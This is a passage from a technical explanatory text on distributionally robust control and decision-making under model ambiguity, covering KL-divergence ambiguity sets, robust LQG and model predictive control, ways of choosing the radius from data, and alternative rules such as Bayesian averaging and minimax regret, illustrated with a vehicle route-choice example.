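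Inflating every covariance by the same factor does not change the policy. Suppose the state and the measurement each have variance 1, so the filter gives the measurement a weight of 1/2. If both variances double, the weight is still 1/2, but if only the state's variance doubles, the weight rises to 2/3. In a system with one state variable and one measurement, equal KL radii for all noise terms multiply all the variances by the same factor (2, at radius 0.153). The robust policy is then identical to the nominal one, so the ambiguity set gives the agent no protection unless some noise terms have larger radii than others.

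Inflating the assumed noise can even make an LQG controller more fragile. In Doyle's example, raising the assumed process-noise intensity from 60 to 252 increases the filter gain from 10 to 18. This reduces the amount by which the actuator can exceed its modelled strength from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The new controller is better suited to large process noise but tolerates less error in g.

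### Errors that grow with the state

To cover errors in the dynamics, the ambiguity set has to depend on the state. If the true matrix is A + ΔA, the agent's model omits a term ΔA x at each step, which acts like noise whose mean depends on the state. The KL divergence of this shifted noise from the nominal noise grows with the square of the state's magnitude, so a fixed radius is too small when the state is far from its target.

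Fochesato and colleagues also study balls with radius ρ + ½|z|², where z is a linear function of the state and the action. Their guarantee for iterative best response no longer applies, because each side's choices now alter what the other may do. Instead, they penalise the divergence at each step, work backwards by dynamic programming, and adjust the penalties to minimise the total. They use a linear approximation for one term in the recursion that depends nonlinearly on the accuracy of the state estimate. The method provably converges, but to the solution of this approximate problem. It covers ambiguity only in the process noise and allows only Gaussian alternatives.

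For σ² = 1 and α = 4, the recursion gives a gain of 2/3, a noise variance of 2 and a mean shift of m, matching the one-step example. The feedback gain now changes, which cannot happen when the ball contains only independent, zero-mean noise.

Fochesato and colleagues tested this controller on an unstable system with small errors in A, over 1,000 runs of 50 steps each. Standard LQG failed to stabilise the system, and its cost rose dramatically. The robust controller's cost was almost the same with the errors as without them, and without them it was only slightly higher than that of standard LQG. A third controller, with a single KL budget for the whole trajectory, performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the fact that nature can use most of the budget on a few steps.

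Their comparison with a Wasserstein controller for heating a building is less informative. The KL controller performed better, but it used a different radius for each step, while the Wasserstein controller used one constant radius. They also set the radii from the true noise distribution, which a real designer would not know. The result may therefore reflect the varying radii more than the choice of divergence.

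### When the ambiguity set makes no difference

Real systems have limits on valves, motors and temperatures, which LQG does not account for. *Model predictive control* includes these limits in its planning. At each step, the controller finds the best plan within the limits over a short horizon, carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. A *terminal cost* approximates the cost of everything after the horizon.

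McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, ask what a robust version gains for linear systems with quadratic costs. Their ambiguity set contains zero-mean noise distributions whose covariance lies within a given distance of a nominal one. (The distance is related to Wasserstein, not KL.) For a common choice of terminal cost, they prove that the long-run average cost is exactly

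tr(G′PGΣ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, G describes how the noise enters the system, P is the terminal cost matrix and Σ is the true noise covariance. Neither the nominal covariance nor the radius appears. The robust controller, one that trusts a wrong covariance, and one that plans its costs as if there were no noise all have the same long-run performance.

The terminal cost is the cost of controlling the system forever without limits, obtained from the Riccati equation of linear-quadratic control. Around the target there is a region in which the controller designed without limits still satisfies them all, whatever the noise does. Inside this region, the first action does not affect the term that the noise adds to the planned cost, so every version of the controller chooses the linear regulator's action. The state enters the region with probability one and then stays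 there, so the ambiguity set can affect actions only before entry, and the costs from that period do not change the long-run average. In the scalar system x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t with cost x² + u², the long-run cost is about 1.62 times the true noise variance for every such ambiguity set.

The proof assumes that the controller observes the state exactly and that the noise is bounded, independent over time and identically distributed, with mean zero and a positive chance of being arbitrarily small. These conditions exclude errors that depend on the state, as in Doyle's example. The proof also requires the region around the target to exist, which it typically does not when the target lies on or very near a limit. Chemical plants, for instance, often run at their maximum flow rates. Noise then matters to the decision because the controller can correct a disturbance in one direction but not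 the other, so it may be better to keep some distance from the limit.

McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani illustrate this with two state variables and an input that cannot be negative. They chose a true covariance within the set that was especially harmful. The best radius, about 0.11, reduced the average cost by roughly 13 per cent compared with a radius of 0.01. Larger radii raised the cost, and a radius that is too large can give a higher cost than treating the wrong covariance as correct. In a model of an oil fractionator with 20 state variables, also with a target on a limit, the reduction was only 0.2 per cent, which they did not consider worth the extra computation.

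Performance guarantees can be misleading here. A theorem in the same paper bounds the long-run cost by the largest value of tr(G′PGΣ) over the ambiguity set, so the bound rises with the radius even where the actual cost does not change. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) similarly bounds its controller's average cost in terms of the radius and limits on the noise moments. Such a bound shows that the controller cannot do arbitrarily badly, but not whether it does better than an ambiguity-unaware controller. For linear systems, that depends on whether the noise distribution affects the best action, which it can do through the state estimate, nearby constraints, or errors that vary with the state.

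### Nonlinear systems

With nonlinear dynamics, Gaussian noise does not stay Gaussian as it passes through the system, so the exact results above no longer apply. In *Ambiguity Tube MPC*, Wu, Villanueva and Houska (2022) describe a controller that propagates an ambiguity set of state distributions forward through the dynamics and evaluates cost and risk over the resulting "tube" of sets. They establish conditions under which such controllers are stable, for both linear and nonlinear systems.

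Solving a series of linear problems takes less computation. The *iterative linear-quadratic regulator* (iLQR) starts from a guessed trajectory, approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around it, solves that problem, and repeats from the improved trajectory. Nishimura, Mehr and colleagues (2021) built a robust version for robots, *RAT iLQR* (RAT stands for "risk auto-tuning"). The nominal noise is Gaussian, and a single KL ball limits how far the true noise distribution over the whole planning horizon can be from the nominal one.

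As with a trajectory ball in a Markov decision process, the controller searches for the best α by minimising entropic risk for each value it tries. In RAT iLQR, the inner loop minimises the risk with an iLQR-style method, and the outer loop discards values of α so small that the inner problem breaks down. The designer sets the radius and the controller recomputes α as the situation changes, whereas earlier risk-sensitive controllers left the choice of α to the designer.

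The inner loop finds only a locally optimal policy, so the result is not guaranteed to be worst-case optimal for the nonlinear system. The controller also replans at every step with a new KL ball, which resets the allowed divergence to its full amount. It is intended to help robots avoid collisions with pedestrians, whose movements they may predict incorrectly.

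## How the radius is chosen and what it costs

The right radius ρ for a KL ball depends on why the nominal model might be wrong.

### Sampling error and changed conditions

A nominal model can be wrong because the agent estimated it from too little data, because the agent works under different conditions from those that produced the data, or because a simulator leaves something out. More data reduces sampling error but does not correct for a change in conditions.

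Schuurmans and Patrinos designed a controller that re-estimates its ambiguity sets while it runs. They prove that as observations accumulate, its worst-case cost converges from above to the cost of a controller that knows the switching probabilities. The proof assumes that these probabilities never change and that every mode keeps recurring.

Suppose the vehicle has recorded 10,000 summer trips by the short route, with 100 slips. A slip probability above about 0.013 fits this record poorly, so the short route's worst-case cost is about 2.3 and the vehicle takes it. If the slip probability rises to 0.05 in winter, the route costs 6 on average. Another 10,000 summer trips would make the vehicle more confident in a slip probability that is wrong for winter.

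A designer cannot cover both kinds of error by adding two radii, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Raising the slip probability from 0.01 to 0.03 takes 0.013 nats, and raising it from 0.03 to 0.05 takes 0.006. Raising it directly from 0.01 to 0.05 takes 0.041, more than twice the sum of the two steps. A safer method is to find the highest summer probability consistent with the record, then work out how much worse winter could be from there.

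Li and colleagues mention building an ambiguity set either from trajectories collected in the real world or by varying the key parameters of a simulator. If the observations are independent and the environment doesn't change, statistical methods can calculate a radius from the number of observations. With a simulator, the modeller must judge how widely to vary the parameters.

### A radius from a record of trials

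Let p̂ be the observed frequencies in n independent trials and p the true distribution. As with the reversed ball, these frequencies are e^(−nD(p̂||p)) times as probable under p as under p̂. A probability is at most 1, so

P(the observed frequencies are p̂) ≤ e^(−nD(p̂||p)).

With k possible outcomes, there are at most (n + 1)^k possible sets of frequencies, because each outcome's count lies between 0 and n. Adding up the bound over all those whose divergence from p exceeds ρ gives

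P( D(p̂||p) > ρ ) ≤ (n + 1)^k e^(−nρ).

Information theorists call a set of frequencies a "type" and this argument the *method of types*. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) derives the bound this way.

With two outcomes, the factor in front can be much smaller. The slip counts that are too far from p form two tails, one of low counts and one of high counts, and Chernoff's inequality limits the probability of each tail to e^(−nρ). The total is at most 2e^(−nρ). Setting this to 0.05 gives a radius for 95 per cent confidence:

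ρ = ln(40)/n.

For one slip in 100 trips, the Chernoff radius is about 0.037, and slip probabilities from about 0.0001 to 0.064 remain possible. The short route's worst-case cost is then 7.4, so the vehicle takes the long route. The general bound, with its factor of 101², would give a radius of 0.12 and an upper limit of about 0.15 on the slip probability. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.054, so even the Chernoff radius is somewhat cautious.

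If slips continue at one in 100, the vehicle starts taking the short route after just over 400 trips, when the upper limit falls below 0.03. With the exact calculation, it does so after about 300 trips.

This radius limits D(p̂||p), the reversed divergence. The same number is too small for an ordinary ball, which limits D(p||p̂). An ordinary ball of radius 0.037 around 0.01 reaches only 0.047, which is below even the exact limit. It would need a radius of 0.066 to reach 0.064, as the reversed ball does. The difference matters most after 100 trips without a slip, when the reversed ball still contains slip probabilities up to 0.036 but the ordinary ball contains only zero.

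With k > 2 outcomes and n samples, the radius depends heavily on which inequality the designer uses. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) compares the divergence D(p̂||p) with a gamma distribution of shape k − 1 and rate n. The resulting bound is informative once the radius exceeds (k − 1)/n, whereas the method of types needs a radius larger by a factor of order log(n/k) when n is much larger than k. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) also improves on the method of types for every sample size, especially when there are many outcomes.

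*Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) shows that, as the number of trials n grows, the distribution of n times the divergence approaches a gamma distribution with shape (k − 1)/2 and rate one, where k is the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes and 100 trials, these results give three different radii for 95 per cent confidence.

| Basis for the radius | Radius for 10 outcomes and 100 trials |
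|---|---|
| Method of types, with an exact count of the types | 0.32 |
| Gamma bound from 2019 | 0.18 |
| Large-sample limit | 0.085 |

The figure from the large-sample limit is an approximation, and the other two are guarantees. The added cost grows roughly with the square root of the radius, so choosing 0.32 instead of 0.085 nearly doubles it.

### The price of robustness

A larger ball contains every model in a smaller one, so a plan's worst-case cost never falls as the radius grows. The cost the agent actually incurs depends on the true model and can rise or fall. The table shows both costs for the two routes, with ordinary balls around a slip probability of 0.01.

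| Radius | Worst-case cost of the short route | Route chosen | Expected cost if the slip probability is 0.01 | Expected cost if it is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | short | 2 | 6 |
| 0.0132 | 4 | either | 2 or 4 | 6 or 4 |
| 0.1 | 9.05 | long | 4 | 4 |
| 4.6 | 101 | long | 4 | 4 |

The price of robustness is zero for every radius below 0.0132 and 2 for every radius above it, so the radius only needs to be on the correct side of 0.0132. The ball does not have to contain the true model either. For example, a ball needs a radius of 0.041 nats to include a slip probability of 0.05, but the vehicle already takes the long route at a radius of 0.02.

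Most plans can be adjusted gradually. Suppose the long route is closed, but the vehicle can buy grit, and spending g on it multiplies the slip probability by e^(−g). Under the nominal model the expected cost is 1 + g + e^(−g), which is lowest at g = 0, so the ambiguity-unaware vehicle buys none. The robust vehicle uses a ball of the same radius, centered on the slip probability that remains after gritting. The slip probabilities in the last two columns are those without grit.

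| Radius | Spending on grit | Worst-case cost | Expected cost if the slip probability is 0.01 | Expected cost if it is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 5.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 3.48 | 2.20 | 4.18 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 7.05 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 19.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

At radius 0.01, the robust plan costs 0.20 more than the nominal plan if the nominal model is correct, and 1.82 less if the slip probability is really 0.05. The increase is small because the nominal cost is almost flat near its minimum. For small radii, spending on grit grows roughly with the square root of the radius, and the price of robustness grows roughly in proportion to the radius.

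At radius 1 the robust vehicle does worse than the ambiguity-unaware one in both columns. It spends so much on grit that it does worse even when the nominal model is wrong by a factor of five in the direction it guards against. Abdulsamad, Dorau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Distributionally Robust Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertain Dynamics via Relative Entropy Trust-Regions* that a very broad set can cripple the optimisation, and that a narrow one can undermine the robustness it was meant to provide.

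The cost at a slip probability of 0.05 falls and then rises again down the table, but the worst-case cost rises steadily, so it can't be used to detect this.

### Guarantees for the plan instead of the model

A confidence region is a set that contains the true model with, say, 95 per cent probability. Designers often want something more modest: a plan and a figure that the plan's expected cost will exceed with a probability of at most 5 per cent. This is the *percentile criterion*. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, state it for rewards. For costs, it asks for the policy π with the lowest value of y such that

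P( expected cost of π under p ≤ y ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the Bayesian version, the agent starts with a prior over models, and the probability is over models p given the data. With δ = 0 the agent plans for the worst model that the data and the prior allow, and with δ = 0.5 it minimises the median expected cost. The percentile is taken over the expected costs under different models, so it reflects uncertainty about the slip probability but not random variation within a single trip. With a uniform prior and one slip in 100 trips, the slip probability has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.046. The short route therefore has a value of 5.6 at δ = 0.05, compared with the worst case of 7.4 from the Chernoff radius.

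Delage and Mannor proved in 2010 that finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, but robust planning offers a substitute. The robust policy's expected cost can exceed its worst-case cost over the ambiguity set only when the true model is outside that set. If the set is a confidence region, the probability of this is at most δ. Behzadian and colleagues point out that this proof does not require the set to be rectangular.

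The guarantee holds if the set contains the true model, but it may also hold if the true model lies outside. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) concludes that a 95 per cent confidence region is larger than a 95 per cent guarantee requires.

For a fixed plan whose cost has standard deviation σ, the average over a large number n of trials has a standard error of σ/√n, so a one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit lies 1.645σ/√n above the observed mean. The worst-case mean over a small KL ball of radius ρ lies about σ√(2ρ) above it. These margins are equal when ρ is about 1.35/n, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. A ball that contains the whole true distribution with 95 per cent probability needs a larger radius, because it must also allow for errors that don't raise this plan's expected cost.

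| Number of outcomes | Radius to cover the true distribution | Radius to limit one plan's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9/n | 1.35/n |
| 10 | 8.5/n | 1.35/n |
| 100 | 62/n | 1.35/n |

With 100 outcomes, the confidence region has about 46 times the necessary radius and adds almost seven times as much to the cost.

The saving is harder to achieve over many steps. In a Markov decision process, the cost of landing in a state depends on the value function, which depends on the policy, which in turn depends on the ambiguity set. Russel and Petrik get round this circle by guessing:

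1. Start with one candidate value function.
2. For each state and action, use samples from the posterior to find a high percentile of the expected next cost under each candidate.
3. Build the smallest set that contains, for each candidate, at least one model whose expected cost is that high.
4. Solve the robust problem. If the resulting value function fails the same test, add it to the candidates and repeat from step 2.

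The set only has to contain a model that is at least as bad as the true one under the agent's final value function, even if it excludes the true model. The procedure may not terminate, so the program falls back on an ordinary Bayesian region after 100 rounds. The procedure also needs a prior, because the proof relies on the final value function being fixed given the data. A guarantee without a prior has to hold across all the records that the environment might have produced, and the value function differs from one record to the next.

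Russel and Petrik measure distance by the *L1 norm*, the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. The standard region without a prior then has a radius of

√( (2/n) log(SA·2^S/δ) )

for S states, A actions and n observations of each pair. With two actions, 100 observations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.44 for six states and 0.92 for 50, when no two distributions are more than 2 apart.

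The new sets were tested on simulated data, including a six-state benchmark called RiverSwim and a model of a growing population. On RiverSwim, they gave much tighter estimates of the achievable return than the Bayesian confidence regions, which were only slightly better than the standard region. None of the robust methods violated its guarantee in any run, although the 95 per cent level permits violations in one run out of 20, so even the new sets were more cautious than necessary.

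### The least conservative estimate

Another argument for a particular set starts from the reliability of its cost estimates. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) considers every continuous rule that turns observed frequencies into an estimate of each decision's expected cost. The agent picks the decision with the lowest estimate and suffers *out-of-sample disappointment* if that decision's true expected cost is higher than the estimate.

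An agent that uses the raw frequencies often underestimates the expected cost of its decision. If the true slip probability is 0.03, a vehicle with a record of 100 trips underestimates the short route's cost about 42 per cent of the time. Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of this error, called disappointment, to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution, and look for the rule that gives the lowest estimates while meeting this requirement. They prove that the only such rule is to use the worst-case expected cost over all models p with D(p̂||p) ≤ r.

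An agent that uses the worst case over the KL ball can be disappointed only when the true model lies outside it, and the probability of that shrinks like e^(−rn). Suppose another rule gives a lower estimate at some frequencies p̂. Then the ball contains a model p, with D(p̂||p) slightly below r, under which the decision's expected cost exceeds that estimate. If p is the true model, the probability of observing frequencies close to p̂ shrinks like e^(−nD(p̂||p)). This is slower than e^(−rn), so the rule breaks the requirement.

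The requirement is stated without reference to ambiguity sets, so the result is a strong argument for worst-case planning. However, it supports the reversed ball, and Van Parys and colleagues note that most earlier work on KL sets used the ordinary order. They also discuss results by Gupta and by Lam showing that KL and chi-squared sets with suitable radii are both optimal under less demanding criteria. The theorem covers a single decision with finitely many outcomes and requires data from the same distribution that the agent will face.

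The required rate keeps the radius r the same however long the record becomes, so the agent is permanently cautious. With r = 0.037, the vehicle still assigns the short route a cost of about 7.4 after a million trips with one slip per 100, so it never takes that route. In return, the limit on the probability of disappointment falls to about 10⁻¹⁶ after only 1,000 trips. A designer who accepts a fixed limit of 5 per cent can shrink the radius in proportion to 1/n, as the Chernoff formula does, but then the probability of disappointment need not decline exponentially.

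*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) describes a direct trade-off between low cost estimates and a low probability of disappointment. It too treats an ambiguity set as a device for turning data into decisions, regardless of whether the set contains the true model. In its numerical test, the probability of disappointment fell almost linearly on a logarithmic scale as the sample grew, so the decay rate described it well even for finite samples.

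### Radii that vary by state

In a problem with many states, the agent usually knows some far better than others. Behzadian and colleagues therefore calculate a separate radius for each state and action. They draw many models from the posterior and use the average of these draws as the nominal model. For each state and action, they measure how far each draw lies from the average and set the radius so that a share 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws falls inside. They use L1 and related norms, but the same procedure works with KL divergence.

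Dividing δ by the number of state-action pairs ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains its true distribution, but it also makes each set larger. With 100 pairs, the Chernoff radius for an event observed over 100 trials rises from 0.037 to 0.083. Behzadian and colleagues consider the method impractical when there are very many states and actions.

Suppose the vehicle has recorded ten slips in 1,000 trips and four tows in 20 hours of waiting in the ditch. Each hour of waiting costs 20. For joint confidence of 95 per cent, each radius is ln(80)/n, where n is the number of trips or hours observed. This gives 0.0044 for the slip and 0.22 for the tow. The slip probability could then be as high as 0.022 and the hourly tow probability as low as 0.031, so the ditch could cost about 640 and the short route about 15.

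Separate radii also show which data would help. With 10,000 trips instead of 1,000 and the same slip rate, the short route's worst-case cost would fall to about 9.5. With 200 hours of towing records instead of 20 and the same tow rate, it would fall to about 4.6. The extra 180 hours of records lower the cost more than the extra 9,000 trips because towing is the most uncertain part of the model.

A set's shape matters as well as its size. Behzadian and colleagues show that the loss from using a robust policy, relative to the best percentile guarantee, is at most

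(largest span of any set) / (1 − γ).

The span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values of the next step across the models in the set, so width in directions that hardly affect the value adds little to the span. In one example, two common outcomes each have a reward of 0.25 and a rare one has a reward of −1. Two sets of about the same volume each contain 80 per cent of the posterior draws. The set that weights errors in all three probabilities equally guarantees a return of −0.06. The other gives more weight to errors in the rare outcome's probability, which makes it narrower in that direction, and it guarantees 0.16.

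They then compared equal and optimised weights on five simulated problems, with δ = 0.05. The table shows the gap between the best return under the average model and the guaranteed return, divided by the absolute value of the best return. When the best return is positive, a gap above 1 means the guaranteed return is negative.

| Problem | With a prior, equal weights | With a prior, optimised weights | Without a prior, equal weights | Without a prior, optimised weights |
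|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Optimised weights reduced the gap by an average factor of 2.8 with a prior and 1.6 without one, though most of the reduction without a prior came from two small problems. These figures describe the guaranteed return, which can be far below what the policy actually earns. Iyengar's stopping problems give a better idea of how much reward is lost by being robust. In those problems, 95 per cent KL balls reduced reward under the estimated model by about 15 per cent.

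A designer can limit the total divergence over a trajectory instead of setting a radius for each time step. Abdulsamad and colleagues do this with a KL ambiguity set around a distribution over the parameters of a robot's dynamics. The worst case can then concentrate the divergence at the time steps where it does the most harm.

In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) use the same radius in every state, but the multiplier α varies because the same amount of divergence reduces the value more in some states than in others. Searching for α at every step would take too long, so they train a neural network to predict it from the state and, optionally, the action. A rough prediction is often good enough because a small error in α produces an error in the worst-case value proportional to its square.

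Some designers avoid choosing a radius by simulating m possible next states and planning for the worst of them. Kim and Sreenath point out that this amounts to a radius of at least log m. For 100 simulated states, log m is 4.6 nats, the last row of the route table. The agent also becomes more cautious as it simulates more states, even though the extra simulation provides no new reason to doubt the model.

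### Choosing a radius for changed conditions

A designer cannot calculate from the length of the record how different next winter will be, but one with records from several environments can at least measure how much they differed in the past. Suppose the vehicle's nominal slip probability is 0.01, and the true probability in three past seasons was 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. These lie at 0, 0.004 and 0.041 nats from the nominal model, so an ordinary ball of radius 0.041 covers all three.

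Another option is to tune the radius on held-out environments. The designer computes a robust policy for each of several radii, tests each policy in environments not used to build the nominal model, and keeps the radius whose policy performs best. This measures actual performance, so it can detect excess caution that a worst-case figure would not show.

The best radius depends on the test the designer uses, and the choice of test again reflects the designer's attitude to ambiguity. Over the three seasons, the short route costs 2, 3 and 6, an average of 3.67, while the long route always costs 4. A designer who minimises the average cost will choose a radius below 0.0132, and one who minimises the highest cost will choose a radius above it. A designer who minimises regret would compare each route with the best one for that season.

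Held-out tuning also has its own optimizer's curse. If a designer tries 20 radii on three environments, the radius that scores best will tend to look better than it is. An unbiased estimate of its performance requires environments that the designer did not use to choose it.

Kim and Sreenath offer a compromise between the average and the worst environment. They simulate several environments with different physical parameters and give each a prior weight. The weights may then shift towards the environments where the policy does badly, as long as their KL divergence from the prior stays within a second budget, κ. At κ = 0 the weights can't move, so the policy is evaluated on its average under the prior. With K equally weighted environments, a budget of log K allows all the weight to move to the worst one.

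For the vehicle's three seasons, the short route's reweighted cost reaches 4 at κ of about 0.019, and above that the vehicle takes the long route. This κ can't be compared with the radius for a single trip, because it measures uncertainty about which season it is and holds the slip probability within each season fixed. An environment outside the collection has zero weight at every κ, so if the designer simulates only mild winters, raising κ will not prepare the vehicle for a severe one.

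## Other rules for acting on a set of models

The radius determines which models the agent considers, but not how it should weigh them against one another. At a radius of 0.02, the KL ball around the vehicle's nominal slip probability of 0.01 runs from 0 to about 0.036. The short route's expected cost then lies between 1 and 4.56, and the long route's is always 4. An agent using the worst-case rule takes the long route, but under several other rules it would take the short one, given the same set.

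### The case for the worst-case rule

The argument for the worst-case rule assumes that the agent has no credible probabilities over the models. Bayesian critics object that an agent can always put a prior over the models, and that a set is at least as arbitrary as a prior. With a ball of radius 0.02, for example, the agent treats a slip probability of 0.035 as possible and one of 0.037 as impossible, even though the two values are nearly equal.

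Defenders answer that the evidence often fails to single out a prior. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys research on beliefs that no Bayesian prior can quantify. This reply is strong when the record is short or comes from different conditions, and weak when the record is long and conditions are stable. If the vehicle has made 10 trips without a slip, a uniform prior gives an average slip probability of 1/12 and an expected cost of 9.3 for the short route. A prior equivalent to one slip in 100 earlier trips gives 1/110 and 1.9. After 100 trips with one slip, the two expected costs are 2.96 and 2.00, and both favour the short route.

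The argument also assumes that the set is right. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object that the hardest environments dominate a robust policy even when they are unlikely or a few observations would rule them out. Suppose the vehicle's set also contains a storm in which either route costs 50. Both routes then have a worst-case cost of 50, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Engelen and colleagues mention work from 2026 on choosing among tied policies without giving up any worst-case value. But if the short route cost 51 in the storm, there would be no tie, and the vehicle would take the long route because of that difference alone.

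The true model may also lie outside the set. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* handles this by allowing the worst case to fall outside the set, subject to a penalty that is zero inside the set and rises with distance from it. With a penalty of 1,000 per nat of KL divergence from the nearest model in the vehicle's ball, the short route's value rises from 4.56 to 4.74. With a penalty of 77 per nat, it rises to about 8. This helps when the set is too small, but it makes the agent more cautious, so it doesn't address the complaint that extreme models dominate.

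Finally, the argument assumes that a guarantee matters more than the average. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) objects that worst-case policies can do badly in most of the possible scenarios. The long route, for instance, costs more across 84 per cent of the vehicle's interval of slip probabilities. But an average over scenarios only helps an agent that meets many of them. A firm with vehicles in a hundred towns, each with its own slip probability, will have costs close to the average. A single vehicle on a single road has one slip probability, and if that is 0.036, the short route's extra cost recurs on every trip.

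### Averaging over models

*Bayesian averaging* uses a prior μ over the models. Write V(π,p) for the expected cost of policy π under model p. The agent then picks the policy that minimises

Σ μ(p) V(π,p),

where the sum runs over the models. The short route's expected cost is linear in the slip probability, so only the mean of the prior matters, and the vehicle takes the short route whenever that mean is below 0.03. A uniform prior over the interval gives the short route a cost of 2.78. Even a prior with all its weight on the two ends would need 84 per cent on the upper end to change the decision.

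Averaging over models is the same as planning for the average model when there is a single decision, but not when there are many steps. Suppose the hourly chance of a tow from the ditch is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal prior weight, and each hour costs 20. Under the average model, the chance is 0.2 and the expected cost of the ditch is 100. Averaging over models gives 133, the mean of the two possible expected costs, 200 and 67. With a slip probability of 0.025, the short route has an expected cost of 3.5 under the average model but 4.3 when averaged over models, so the vehicle should take the long route.

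A full Bayesian agent also plans for what it will learn as it acts. Engelen and colleagues point out that this planning is intractable except in narrow special cases.

*Domain randomisation*, a common method in robotics, is similar to Bayesian averaging. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new physical parameters, such as friction or mass, and the learning algorithm minimises the average cost over the draws. The distribution of the draws is in effect a prior. If the policy has a memory, it can infer the parameters during the episode and adjust. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite earlier work in which training agents with memory over many tasks led to Bayes-optimal behaviour, including a sensible balance between exploring and exploiting. They call the resulting agents ambiguity-neutral, because the agents act in unfamiliar situations as if the odds were known.

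A designer may choose the range of the draws to cover whatever might happen, rather than to express a belief. The range then works much like the radius of a KL ball. If the simulator draws slip probabilities uniformly from 0 to 0.036, the vehicle learns to take the short route. If the designer widens the range to 0.1 without any new evidence about the road, the mean rises to 0.05 and the vehicle learns to take the long route.

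### Preferences between the average and the worst case

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the prior but bend the average. Restated for costs, the agent minimises

Σ μ(p) φ( V(π,p) ),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is Bayesian averaging. If φ curves upwards, the agent gives extra weight to models under which its policy is expensive.

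Let φ(x) = exp(x/θ), with half the prior weight on each end of the vehicle's interval. Multiplying the logarithm of the average of φ by θ gives each route a value in units of cost. At θ = 1 the short route's value is 3.90, and the vehicle takes it. At θ = 0.5 the short route's value is 4.21, and the vehicle takes the long route. As θ approaches zero, the short route's value approaches its worst-case cost, 4.56. This agrees with Klibanoff and colleagues' finding that maxmin expected utility is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

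This rule applies the exponential to the expected cost under each model, whereas entropic risk applies it to the cost itself. Under this rule, a vehicle that knew the slip probability to be 0.01 would value the short route at exactly 2 for every θ. Entropic risk would also penalize the known risk.

The smooth rule has the advantage of separating the agent's beliefs, described by μ, from its dislike of ambiguity, described by φ. Under the worst-case rule, a large set can reflect either weak evidence or caution, and an observer cannot tell which. But the smooth rule requires a prior, so anyone who rejects Bayesian averaging for lack of a credible one has the same reason to reject this rule. Kim and Sreenath's method of reweighting simulated environments within a KL budget belongs to the same family. By the duality formula, its worst-case cost is the minimum over θ of the sum of the smooth value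 with an exponential φ and θ times the budget.

The *variational preferences* of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, need no prior over models. For costs, the agent values a policy at

the maximum over all models p of { V(π,p) − k(p) },

where k(p) is a penalty that says how far-fetched the agent considers model p. If k is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, this is the worst-case rule. If k(p) = αD(p||p0), it is the fixed KL penalty that Hansen and Sargent used, which economists call *multiplier preferences*. With the penalty of 77 used earlier, the vehicle takes the short route, and it would switch to the long one only at an α below about 51.

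Variational preferences rest on a weaker condition than Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Their condition requires the ranking of two bets to stay the same when both are mixed with a constant payoff in any proportion. Maccheroni and colleagues require only that the ranking stay the same when the constant changes and the proportions don't. An agent with variational preferences may therefore rank two bets differently when the stakes double, as the vehicle with a fixed penalty did. Strzalecki gives axioms for multiplier preferences in particular and shows how to measure their parameters from a person's choices, which helps because few people could say directly how much a nat of divergence matters to them.

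### Minimax regret

A high cost can mean that the policy is bad or that the environment is hard for every policy. *Regret* separates the two by subtracting the lowest cost that any policy could have achieved:

reg(π,p) = V(π,p) − V*(p),

where V*(p) is the expected cost of the best policy for model p. The *minimax regret* rule picks the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest.

The short route's largest regret is 0.56, at the top of the interval, where the long route costs that much less. The long route's largest regret is 3, at a slip probability of 0. To minimise its largest regret, the vehicle therefore takes the short route. If it may randomise, it can reduce the largest regret to 0.47 by taking the long route on 16 per cent of trips. Adding the storm doesn't change these results, because it costs 50 on either route and so causes no regret.

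As the ball grows, the vehicle switches to the long route at a radius of about 0.059, where the upper end of the interval reaches 0.06. A uniform prior over the interval would switch at the same point, because with two options whose costs differ linearly in the slip probability, both rules depend only on the interval's midpoint. The worst-case rule switches at a radius of 0.0132.

Minimax regret protects the agent from choosing a plan that turns out to have a much higher cost than another plan. It does not limit the cost itself, so it is unsuitable for a vehicle whose expected cost must not exceed 4.

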